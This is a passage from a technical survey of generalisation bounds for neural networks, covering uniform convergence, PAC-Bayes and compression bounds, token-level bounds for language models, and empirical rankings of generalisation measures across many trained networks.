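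In the linear example, the surrogate could be the classifier with w_2 set to zero. It makes no errors on the training set or new data, so the second and third parts vanish. The first part is 0.00004, the harm that the noise weights do on new data. That figure comes from a direct calculation, not from uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it doesn't fully explain why the original one generalises. Both positions can hold because uniform convergence can partly explain generalisation even where it can't fully explain it.

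Negrea and colleagues applied the method to overparameterised regression. Their surrogate was the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the label noise removed. In another example, modelled on the 2019 theorem, they found that discarding a few bits of information about the training data was enough to restore uniform convergence for the surrogate. They also had to redefine uniform convergence for a sequence of learning problems, because the usual definition assumes that the problem stays fixed as the sample grows, and in these examples the distribution and the set of models change too.

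### No bound is tight everywhere

The 2019 theorem leaves open whether another kind of bound could succeed. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) therefore considered every bound calculated from the trained model and its training set, whatever the method of proof. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true loss for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They proved that no such bound exists in the overparameterised setting, which they define as one where the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn all the distributions under consideration.

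Suppose a set of models can label d equally likely inputs in every possible way, and an algorithm picks one that fits a training set of m ≤ d/2 examples perfectly. The algorithm may have been built to favour this model, which happens to label every input correctly, so its true error is 0. Or the algorithm may have chosen at random among all the labellings that fit, in which case the model gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong and its true error is about 1/4 or more. A bound computed only from the model and the training set has the same value in both cases, so it is at least about 1/8 away from one of the two true errors.

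By the theorem, any estimate must be off by roughly (d − m)/4d in at least half of the cases of one kind or the other, which is 1/8 when m = d/2. The distribution can be ordinary. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of a fixed collection of natural images, half of which serve as training data, with no assumption about how labels relate to images. The earlier example of predicting birthdays from student ID numbers has the same structure.

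A bound might do better if it also took account of the training algorithm. For an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model, the training loss is a good estimate of the true loss. For algorithms that learn, however, Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm does well on a suitable subset of the possible tasks, no estimate of its true loss can be accurate across all of them, even one based on a complete description of the algorithm.

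The main illustration is a task with 11 labels. The correct label is a weighted sum of the input coordinates, modulo 11, with unknown weights. Any two different rules agree on exactly one input in 11, so a learned rule has a true error of either 0 or 10/11. Suppose an algorithm favours one family of rules and returns a rule from it whenever one fits the training set. If the correct rule is in the family, the algorithm does well. If it isn't, a favoured rule may still fit all the training examples and be wrong on 10/11 of the inputs. Nobody can tell from the training data which case holds. With fewer examples than coordinates, no estimate comes within 0.45 of the true error more than 60% of the time, while guessing 0 or 10/11 by coin toss succeeds 50% of the time.

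These rules are relevant to neural networks, although they are very different from photographs or text. With two labels instead of 11, they are parity functions, which indicate whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Even simple networks can represent parity functions, and SGD can learn suitable subsets of them with certain architectures. For parity, the corresponding limit is an accuracy of 0.25. Every algorithm with a favoured family of this kind misses by at least that much with a probability of at least 14%, or at least 32% if the algorithm has no randomness and there are six or more examples.

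Neither theorem shows that a particular bound is loose for a particular network on a particular data set. Gastpar and colleagues accept that other researchers may reject their definition of overparameterisation or may not care about uniform tightness. They advise anyone who proposes a bound to state the distributions or the algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. A bound that depends on both the distribution and the algorithm can be tight. The 2019 theorem covers that case, with one known algorithm and one known distribution, and proves that two-sided uniform convergence sometimes fails to give a tight bound.

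The impossibility results also don't apply to a held-back validation set, because it provides fresh data. A bound that isn't uniformly tight may still track the gap for networks trained in similar ways on natural data, but experiments are needed to find out whether any bound does.

### What newer theories use instead

One response is to replace the set of all possible parameters with the much smaller set that the optimiser visits in a single run. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most bounds of this kind have the same form. Up to constants, the largest one-sided gap along the path is at most

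√( (complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / m )

The complexity term describes the path's geometry. It may be a fractal dimension, like the one in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, or a quantity based on the distances between successive and neighbouring points on the path. The second term is added because the set of models is allowed to depend on the training data.

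Such bounds still cover the worst model in a set, but the set depends on the actual sample. They never compare a model trained on S with a different data set S′, so the 2019 argument doesn't apply to them directly. But the dependence term can bring the problem back. In the linear example, the weights are an exact function of continuous random inputs, so the mutual information between the two is infinite. Leroux and colleagues describe this term as intractable for practical optimisers. The most recent bounds in their survey avoid it by assuming stability, meaning that replacing a few training examples changes the training path only slightly. The path and its stability both result from training, so these bounds could also rise with m.

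Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyse a single training run rather than the worst case. They treat the network's outputs on all the training examples as one long vector. At each moment, the neural tangent kernel, a matrix calculated from the network's gradients, determines the directions in which training can move that vector. Over the whole run, the directions fall into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it had no effect. They prove that error left in the reservoir, including label noise, can't affect any prediction on new data, however large the network is.

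Noise can still enter the signal channel. Under a stability assumption, Litman and Guo show that a real pattern moves test predictions in proportion to the training time t, whereas noise moves them by order t/√m + √(ηt/b), where m is the number of training examples, η the step size and b the batch size. More examples therefore reduce the noise's share of the movement. Litman and Guo also prove that, for squared loss, the movement of the training outputs exactly determines that of the test outputs. In a demonstration, predicted and actual test movements had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%, even though the kernel had at one point changed by 4.8 times its initial size.

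This is a more detailed account of how training affects new predictions than any uniform bound gives, but it can't be used in the same way, because computing the matrices requires the whole training run and part of the test error depends on the unknown true function. Litman and Guo also derive a way to estimate and reduce the true loss without validation data. Their method treats each training example as a stand-in for a new one, which is valid only if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It therefore relies on new data coming from the same distribution, as the older bounds do.

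Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that uniform convergence would leave half of the problem unsolved even if it worked perfectly, because a small gap between training and test error doesn't make a model good. Suppose that an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. A set of 361 straight lines and a set of 361 cubic functions (both in arithmetic modulo 19) each contain a function that fits, but the line predicts that 0 maps to 0 and the cubic predicts 9. The sets are the same size, so a finite-class bound is the same for both if each was fixed in advance. In total, 19^16 functions agree with the three observations, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the 19 possible values.

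Something other than the data must therefore favour the straight line. Ebtekar and colleagues propose a version of Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Programs may use any information the learner already has, so a program that only points to something known counts as short. They prove that another predictor can beat this one only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains information about the data it has to predict. No computer can carry out the full procedure, and the theorem gives no number to compare with a network's measured gap. They offer the procedure as an ideal that general-purpose AI systems may roughly approximate, and consider it unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical neural networks.

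## Bounds that shrink with more data, including those for language models

The straight line and the cubic in the example both fitted the data, so something else had to favour one of them. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds build such a preference into the theorem. A preferred model gets a small complexity term, however many other functions the network could represent. If that term grows more slowly than the training set, the bound shrinks with more data.

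### How a preference enters the bound

The simplest version is the Occam's razor bound described earlier. If P(h) is the weight given to model h in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

where Δ is the range of the loss (1 for an error rate). Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes how to apply this to a neural network. Train the network by any method, compress it, and count the bits C in the file. If the weights favour short files, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, where the second part pays for specifying the file's length. With δ = 0.05, an 8,000-bit file adds about 22 percentage points to the training error when there are 60,000 examples, and about 5 points when there are a million. The second figure assumes that the file stays the same length, although a network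 that has learned from more data may need more bits.

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a distribution Q over models:

average L_D under Q ≤ average L_S under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

Spreading Q over many models makes the complexity term smaller. Suppose P gives equal weight to 1,024 models. If Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,024, or about 6.9. If 64 of them work equally well and Q spreads its weight evenly over those 64, the divergence is ln(1,024/64), or about 2.8. Neural networks can benefit from this because small changes to their weights often leave the predictions almost unchanged.

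### How the bounds became non-vacuous

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks with more parameters than training examples. They placed a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of networks trained on MNIST, then adjusted it to minimise the bound. Wilson notes that the bound was vacuous for random labels, as it should be.

Later researchers tightened PAC-Bayes bounds by using one part of the data to choose P and calculating the bound on the rest. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) question what this achieves. For the bound to be small, P must already be concentrated near a good network, and Q then barely moves away from P. One could simply train on the first part of the data and test on the second. In 13 of the 14 published results of this kind that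 they examined, the ordinary test-set bound was tighter.

Compression bounds don't need such a split. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained networks in a small subspace of the possible weights, rounded the weights and encoded them in a short file. Wilson reports that for a network with millions of parameters, this gave an upper bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error, with 95% confidence. But the compressed network fits its training data less well than an ordinary network, which often makes almost no training errors. *Position* therefore argues that such a bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises. It also finds that the bound's complexity term stays almost flat as the training set grows.

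Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2024, treating whole documents as the independent examples because the words within a document depend on one another. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that this is difficult because modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Getting a non-vacuous bound required compressing the models more than 100-fold, which severely damaged their performance.

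The problem is much smaller if the model is frozen and training selects only a prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* defines P as the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. For detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, ln(1/P) is about 17 for the prompt "Is this hate speech?" when it follows a short description of the task. With 160 labelled examples, the bound limits this prompt's error to 46.8% with 90% confidence, and its test error is 11.2%. For a long prompt optimised only for accuracy, ln(1/P) is about 83. Its bound, recalculated for 160 examples, is 95.3%, although its test error is 14.1%.

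### The marginal-likelihood bound

Most PAC-Bayes bounds for networks compare distributions over weights. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, so two such distributions can be far apart even if they lead to the same predictions. Valle-Pérez and Louis compare distributions over functions instead, and prove that this never increases the divergence.

Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random, untrained weights labels every example in the training set correctly. Statisticians call this the marginal likelihood. The theorem concerns tasks with two classes and a function drawn at random from those that fit the training set, in proportion to their probability under random weights. Its true error ε satisfies

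−ln(1 − ε) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (m − 1)

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and at least 1 − γ over the choice of function. When ε is small, the left side is approximately ε.

P(S) measures how well the network's built-in tendencies suit the labels. If random networks produced every labelling of 10,000 examples equally often, P(S) would be 2^−10,000 and, with δ and γ both 0.05, the bound would be 50.1%, no better than guessing. If P(S) were e^−1,000, which is still extremely small, the bound would fall to 9.7%.

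Each new example can only lower P(S), so the numerator rises with m. The probability of fitting m + 1 examples is the probability of fitting the first m, multiplied by the probability that a function fitting those also gets the next one right. The second factor is 1 minus the current error, so each example adds roughly the current error to ln(1/P(S)). The total is therefore roughly the sum of the errors along the learning curve, and dividing it by m gives their average.

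If the error falls as b·m^−α, with α between 0 and 1, this average approaches b·m^−α/(1 − α). The bound then falls at the same rate as the error and is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − α), or about 1.4 when α is 0.3. If the error probability varies too much between inputs, this factor may be larger, but the rate is the same. The numerator grows as m^(1−α), more slowly than the denominator, whereas the numerators of the norm-based bounds on MNIST grew faster than their √m denominators.

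Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound with 19 architectures on five image datasets, each reduced to two classes, and trained the networks until they made no training errors. As the training set grew, the bound fell at roughly the same rate as the measured error. Both rates depended much more on the dataset than on the architecture. For a simple fully connected network on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the bound reproduced a sudden drop in error between 4,000 and 15,000 examples. Such close agreement was unusual, and the exponents calculated from the bounds differed somewhat from the measured ones.

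The calculated values are estimates, not guarantees. P(S) is far too small to measure by generating random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximated it using the theory of infinitely wide networks and a second numerical method whose error they could not bound. The theorem also assumes exact random sampling from the functions that fit. They cite evidence that SGD roughly samples this way, but their calculated bound can't capture the effects of the optimiser or layer width. The calculation takes time proportional to m³, so it is impractical much beyond 100,000 examples.

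The argument also assumes the power law. It shows why the bound should follow the learning curve, but not why the error falls.

### A token-level bound for language models

Finzi and colleagues study compute-optimal language models, which are trained to reach the lowest loss for a given computing budget. This requires increasing parameters and training tokens (words or parts of words) together as the budget grows, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Because this ratio is the same at every scale, counting parameters gives no reason to expect larger models to generalise better.

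Their bound uses individual tokens rather than documents. At each position in the training text, the preceding text stays fixed and a hypothetical next token is drawn from the true distribution of what could follow. The token-level risk is the model's expected loss on this new token, averaged over all m positions. The loss is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the token, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

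For a model fixed in advance, the expected loss minus the actual loss at each position averages zero, whatever came before. Mathematicians call the running total of such differences a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where each bet may depend on earlier results, so the tokens need not be independent. Azuma's inequality does for martingales what Hoeffding's does for independent examples, and Lotfi and colleagues used it for token-level bounds in a second paper in 2024. A union bound weighted by code length again extends the result to trained models. The complexity per token is

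C = ( bits in the model × ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ) ) / m

where |K| is the number of settings available for tuning the inequality. The part with |K| is negligible for a large training set.

Azuma's inequality gives a margin proportional to Δ√C. Finzi and colleagues prove a sharper inequality, based on one that David Freedman published in 1975:

token-level risk − training loss ≤ ΔC + Σ√C

Here Δ limits how far the loss on one token can exceed the expected loss if the token were drawn from the model's own predictions. The loss variation Σ measures the typical size of the difference between those two losses. Since C is well below 1, it is smaller than √C, so it helps that the large factor Δ now multiplies C. The other term still contains √C, but there it is multiplied by Σ, which is small if the model's losses are usually close to their expected values.

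Two further steps make the bound usable. A model can give the correct token a probability near zero, which makes the loss arbitrarily large. Finzi and colleagues therefore smooth the predictions by mixing in a small share of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. They also quantise the model, which means rounding its weights so that each takes only b bits. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the final bound on the token-level risk of the smoothed, quantised model is

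training loss of the original model + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding.

In their example, V is 50,000, b is 3 and there are 20 tokens per parameter, so C is 3 × ln 2 / 20, or about 0.104. They take the loss variation and the quantisation gap to be about 0.1 each.

| Term | Source of the cost | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
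| C ln V | Complexity of the model | 1.13 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.46 |
| Quantisation gap | Rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.71 |

Finzi and colleagues round C up to 1/9 and ln V up to 11, which gives about 1.8. The training loss of such a model is about 2 nats, so the bound on its token-level risk is about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. Guessing evenly from the whole vocabulary gives a loss of 10.8, so the bound is informative. It is still far from tight, because the actual gap between training loss and risk tends to be very small when a model sees its training data only once or a few times.

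The bound falls much further if the training set grows while the model stays the same size. With 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, C falls to about 0.010 and the four terms add up to about 0.37 nats, provided the loss variation and the quantisation gap stay at 0.1.

### Why the bound improves with scale

When the parameters grow with the data, C stays the same for any fixed number of bits per parameter. The improvement must then come from the loss variation and the quantisation gap. Finzi and colleagues measured both in the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used versions saved after about 20 training tokens per parameter and quantised them to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly.

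The loss variation fell as 0.27 + 8,337·N^−0.54, where N is the number of parameters, from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. The 0.1 in the worked example is therefore optimistic, although using 0.3 would add only about 0.06 nats. The quantisation gap also shrank in larger models, but these two terms make up only a fraction of a nat. At 4 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the complexity and smoothing terms add up to about 2.0 nats at every scale, so the bound on the gap cannot fall below that unless larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

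Some evidence suggests that they do. Other researchers have found that larger models tolerate coarser rounding, although Finzi and colleagues saw only a small effect with the method they used. They also estimate the information in a model using prequential coding, which doesn't count parameters.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained models. The sender uses the model's prediction to encode the first token, both train on that token, and they repeat this for the whole text. Better predictions give shorter codes, and the message length equals the sum of the losses during training. The receiver ends up with the text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the text with the trained model from the message length gives an estimate of the information in the model. This estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level, much like the sum of errors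 in the marginal-likelihood bound.

This information grows roughly as m^0.63 under the usual scaling law for language models, and as about m^0.5 in a fit to the Pythia models. Both rates are slower than the growth in the number of tokens, so C falls with scale. For models of Pythia's size, the resulting bound is looser than the one from counting bits. The fitted curves suggest that the prequential estimate of complexity becomes smaller than the bit-counting estimate at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

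As the data grows, the smoothing term √(2C) would come to dominate this version of the bound. Under the scaling law it falls as about m^−0.19, so using 16 times as much data, with the parameters increased in proportion, would shrink it only by a factor of about 1.7. Finzi and colleagues think a better treatment of very large losses could remove this term. A more basic problem is that the subtraction gives an estimate of the model's information, not a strict upper limit. They also acknowledge that the method infers low complexity from the training curve without explaining why the curve has that shape.

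### What the language-model bound doesn't guarantee

The theorem applies to the smoothed, quantised model. It doesn't limit the original model's loss on new tokens, even though the right side of the formula contains that model's training loss, because the quantisation gap compares the two models only on the training data.

The bound also averages over contexts already in the training set. If the preceding text always determines the next token, as in many copies of a standard software licence, redrawing that token always gives the same one. The token-level gap is then exactly zero for every model, including one that memorised the licence and can't predict anything else. Finzi and colleagues say that good predictions in the training contexts should intuitively carry over to new sequences, but that this step still needs to be understood. The bound gives no guarantee for a new mix of documents,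 where both the contexts and the next-token probabilities may differ. It also doesn't limit how much worse text written by the model is than natural text.

### Bounds for unmodified networks

In several recent papers, researchers try to bound a network's error without compressing or randomising the network. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the space of images into 200 regions and calculate a bound from the number of training images in each. They apply it to 30 networks of up to 645 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. With randomly placed regions, the bounds on the true error range from about 40% to 56%, while the test errors range from 12% to 30%.

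These results are not reliable guarantees. With random regions, the bound is the training error plus 36.651 percentage points for every network. A lookup table could store the correct label of each training image and give a wrong label to any other image. It would make no training errors, so the formula would limit its true error to 36.7%, but its true error would be close to 100%. The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training set, so the lookup table is a counterexample to it.

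Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, instead pair the network with a simpler surrogate that has a good bound of its own. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so its true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the rate of disagreement. They bound that rate using fresh unlabelled data. They compared several versions of their bound with older ones, using a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

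| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10^8 | 3.8 × 10^21 |
| Region-based bound | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Measured test error | 0.5 | 5.8 |

The region-based bound, from Than and Phan, is close to the 90% error of random guessing on both datasets, even though one task is much harder than the other. The surrogate bounds are far better, but the best of them relies on held-out testing, with the surrogate trained on a random subset of the training data and tested on the rest. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 also gets most of its accuracy from an earlier stage, in which the network trained on half of the training set. The changes after that stage compress to only about 30 bytes and barely improve accuracy. The surrogate's own error bound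 is 20.2%, and its disagreement with the original network adds another 15 points.

Bazinet and colleagues bounded the loss of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, when it classified product reviews. The measured loss was 0.010 and the bound was 0.152, which is barely non-vacuous because the maximum loss was 0.18. These comparisons use one training-set size for each dataset, so they provide evidence about how tight the bounds are, but not about whether they track growing training sets.

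*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bases its complexity term on a language model's internal features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The complexity is the amount of information needed to specify which features the model uses on ordinary text. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound on the loss is 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. For GPT-2 Small, the figures are 14.84 and 15.62.

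The selected features are hardly sparse, since Gemma-2B used 16,001 of the 16,384 in its dictionary. The complexity term contributes about 6.5 bits to its bound. Listing the 383 unused features would specify the same set and reduce that to about 2.2 bits. More importantly, the bound's sample is 70,000 held-out sequences and the model stays frozen, so the bound shrinks with more evaluation data and doesn't include the size of the training set. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound. With the same sample, the margin would be less than 0.1 bits. They argue that their version shows how generalisation relates to the structure of the model's representations.

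### Whether a tight bound explains generalisation

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning doesn't require a new theory of generalisation "and it never did". He says generalisation depends on which solutions a model is biased towards, not how many it can represent. One of his examples is a polynomial of order 150 with larger penalties on higher powers of x. It can fit pure noise, but it fits simple data with a simple curve. VC and Rademacher bounds grow with a model's ability to fit noise, while PAC-Bayes and compression bounds depend on the solution that training finds.

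Wilson applies the same reasoning to large networks. Extra parameters make them more flexible, but larger networks can also compress to smaller files after training, so their bounds can get tighter. He also points to a test proposed by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, which requires a measure of generalisation to distinguish networks that learned real labels from those that learned random ones. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, such as the 2017 MNIST bounds, pass this test.

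Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that a small PAC-Bayes bound may only show that P already favoured good models. They prove that, for most such bounds, the best obtainable value depends only on the distribution of training errors among models drawn from P. Two problems with the same error distribution therefore get the same best bound, even if one has real labels and the other random ones. Their best bounds can differ only if models drawn from P tend to fit real labels better than random ones.

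They also calculate how strong this preference must be. To guarantee an error of at most 1.5% from 60,000 examples with one standard bound, P must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10^−12 to models with a training error below 1.65%. This is hard to satisfy. Random guessing on MNIST would reach that training error with a probability below 10^−50,000. Even a method that had already sorted the digits perfectly into 20 groups, but labelled the groups at random, would do so with a probability of only about 10^−20.

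This objection affects what counts as an explanation, but it doesn't refute Wilson's mathematics. A compression bound proves that a network which fits its training data and has a short description will generalise to new data from the same distribution. It doesn't explain why training on natural data produces such networks, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger models favour compressible solutions. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that the 2022 compression bounds contain a real insight about generalisation, but they credit it to the idea of favouring compressible networks rather than to the PAC-Bayes theorem.

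## How bounds compare with measured gaps

Researchers who propose a bound usually test it on a few networks they chose themselves. Others have trained hundreds or thousands of networks and checked whether many different bounds rise and fall with the measured gap. These larger comparisons usually omit the constants and small terms that make a bound a guarantee, so most of the quantities compared are generalisation measures, not bounds.

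### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and calculated about 40 measures for each. Their main set contains 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven factors with three settings each: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). They trained every network to the same loss. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in their gaps.

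Each measure was scored with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. A measure ranks a pair of networks correctly if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is a perfectly reversed ranking.

A measure can get a high τ by capturing a single factor. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure which captured only depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ among networks that differ in just one factor, and averaged the results over the seven factors to get a score they call Ψ. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

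| Measure | τ over all pairs | Ψ | Worst factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | depth, −0.908 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | dropout, −0.833 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | depth, −0.909 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | learning rate, 0.049 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | dropout, −0.359 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | dropout, 0.148 |

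The spectral-norm bound is one of those that rose with training-set size on MNIST. Here it correlated negatively with the gap for all seven factors. Its τ of −0.537 means that it ranked only about 23% of pairs correctly, so choosing the network with the higher bound would have more often identified the one with the smaller gap.

Sharpness depends on how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. The magnitude-aware version, which scales each change to the size of the weight, had the best Ψ of all the measures. Its Ψ was higher than the 0.487 of an "oracle" that ranked networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Over all pairs, however, the oracle scored 0.714, far higher than the magnitude-aware measure.

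To look for evidence of causation, Jiang and colleagues also calculated how much a measure's ranking of two networks reveals about the ranking of their gaps when up to two of the factors are already known. The spectral bound did best among the main norm-based measures, because the test ignores whether the two rankings agree or are reversed, so a consistently wrong ranking is still informative.

Training-set size was not one of the seven factors, so these results don't show what happens to any measure as data is added. The networks were also fairly small, and all of them classified images.

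### How an average can hide a wrong sign

Suppose we train eight networks, one for each combination of two depths, two learning rates, and dropout on or off. The gaps are in percentage points, and the measure is invented.

| Network | Gap, dropout off | Gap, dropout on | Measure, dropout off | Measure, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, low learning rate | 20 | 18 | 80 | 85 |
| Shallow, high learning rate | 15 | 13 | 60 | 65 |
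| Deep, low learning rate | 10 | 8 | 40 | 45 |
| Deep, high learning rate | 5 | 3 | 20 | 25 |

The measure ranks 24 of the 28 pairs of networks correctly and 4 incorrectly, so τ is 20/28, or about 0.71. The four incorrect pairs are exactly those that differ only in dropout, which always reduces the gap but raises the measure. Averaging τ over the three factors lowers the score to (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, which is still positive.

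The sharpness bound had the same problem in the real data. Its Ψ of 0.398 was among the best, but it misranked about two thirds of the pairs of networks that differed only in dropout.

### The worst case instead of the average

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory is only as strong as its worst prediction. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, with ten random seeds each. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and the training sets had 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images. They tested 24 measures and divided each by √m, where m is the number of training images.

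An "environment" is a comparison between two combinations of settings that differ in one factor, such as 12,500 versus 25,000 images. Ten seeds on each side give 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure and the gap move in opposite directions, with more weight on pairs whose gaps differ more. It excludes pairs whose gaps differ by so little that the difference could easily be noise from the test set, which for 10,000 test images means less than about two percentage points. A measure's final score is its highest sign-error in any environment.

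All 24 measures got the worst possible score of 1. Each measure had at least one change that it predicted wrongly in every pair that counted.

Most measures did well when only the training-set size changed. The exceptions included some products of Frobenius norms, which rose as the training set grew, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Dziugaite and colleagues note that they might have missed these cases by looking only at averages.

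This success is weaker evidence than it may seem. The gap usually falls as the training set grows, so even the parameter count divided by the training set size m passes the test. The test also checks only the direction of change. If the gap fell as m^−0.1 and a bound fell as m^−0.5, the sign-error would be zero, even though 16 times as much data would shrink the gap by 24% and the bound by 75%.

The effects of architecture changes were harder to predict. Width had so little effect that only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after removing the noise, and every measure had a worst-case error close to 1 in those. For depth, many measures failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when the depth rose from three blocks to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On SVHN alone, the path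 norm predicted the effect of depth correctly in every environment.

The worst-case score is harsh, since one bad environment among thousands is enough to give a measure the lowest mark. Dziugaite and colleagues use the score to find where a measure fails, then look for groups of environments in which it is reliable. They don't expect a theory to hold under every possible change.

### Seven criteria for a bound

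Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that neither the average nor the worst case is the right score for every purpose. They propose seven criteria for a theory that predicts the error on new data:

1. The prediction rises with the difficulty of the data. It should be higher for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and higher still if some labels are wrong.
2. It follows the same trend as the true error when the training set grows.
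3. It captures differences between architectures, and also explains why adding parameters to an already large network has so little effect.
4. It captures differences between optimisers and other training choices.
5. It is close to the true error, or at least non-vacuous.
6. People can compute it efficiently.
7. It comes with a proof whose assumptions hold where people use it.

A bound needs to show the right trend with training-set size if it is used to decide whether to collect more data, but not if it is used to search for a better architecture. Valle-Pérez and Louis conclude that their marginal-likelihood bound meets the criteria on data difficulty, training-set size, architecture and closeness to measured values. They call the results on rigour and the computation required promising but not conclusive. The bound doesn't meet the criterion on optimisers.

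### Path norms that change shape

*Position*, by Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis, examines the size and shape of whole curves as well as the direction of change. Its main example is the path norm, which correlated positively with the gap for every factor in the main results from Jiang and colleagues. The calculation starts by multiplying the squared weights along each route from input to output and adding up the products. Zhang and Louis then divide this sum by m and take the square root.

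They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on 100 to 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew, faster than the test error. With Adam, another common optimiser, at the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and no longer fell steadily. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error hardly differed between the three settings.

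Whether the path norm appears to track the gap therefore depends on choices that barely affect the gap. The curves for other measures also changed shape with such choices. For DenseNet-121, another image network, the Frobenius distance from initialisation fell steadily with SGD but fell and then rose with Adam. Only the curve for the parameter count stayed the same throughout.

Some measures also keep changing after the network has stopped improving. In a run with Adam, ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly by about epoch 114 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Its path norm, which had been rising from about 0.01 towards 1, kept rising after that point, while the test error stayed on a similar scale. With SGD, the path norm slowly fell after the network had fitted the training set. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam amplifies growth that still lowers the cross-entropy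 loss at this stage.

### Whether the measures follow the data

The path norm also responds inconsistently to wrong labels. Zhang and Louis trained networks on 10,000 FashionMNIST images and corrupted a growing share of the labels, which makes the test error rise. As that share grew, the path norm fell under SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 but rose with a learning rate of 0.1.

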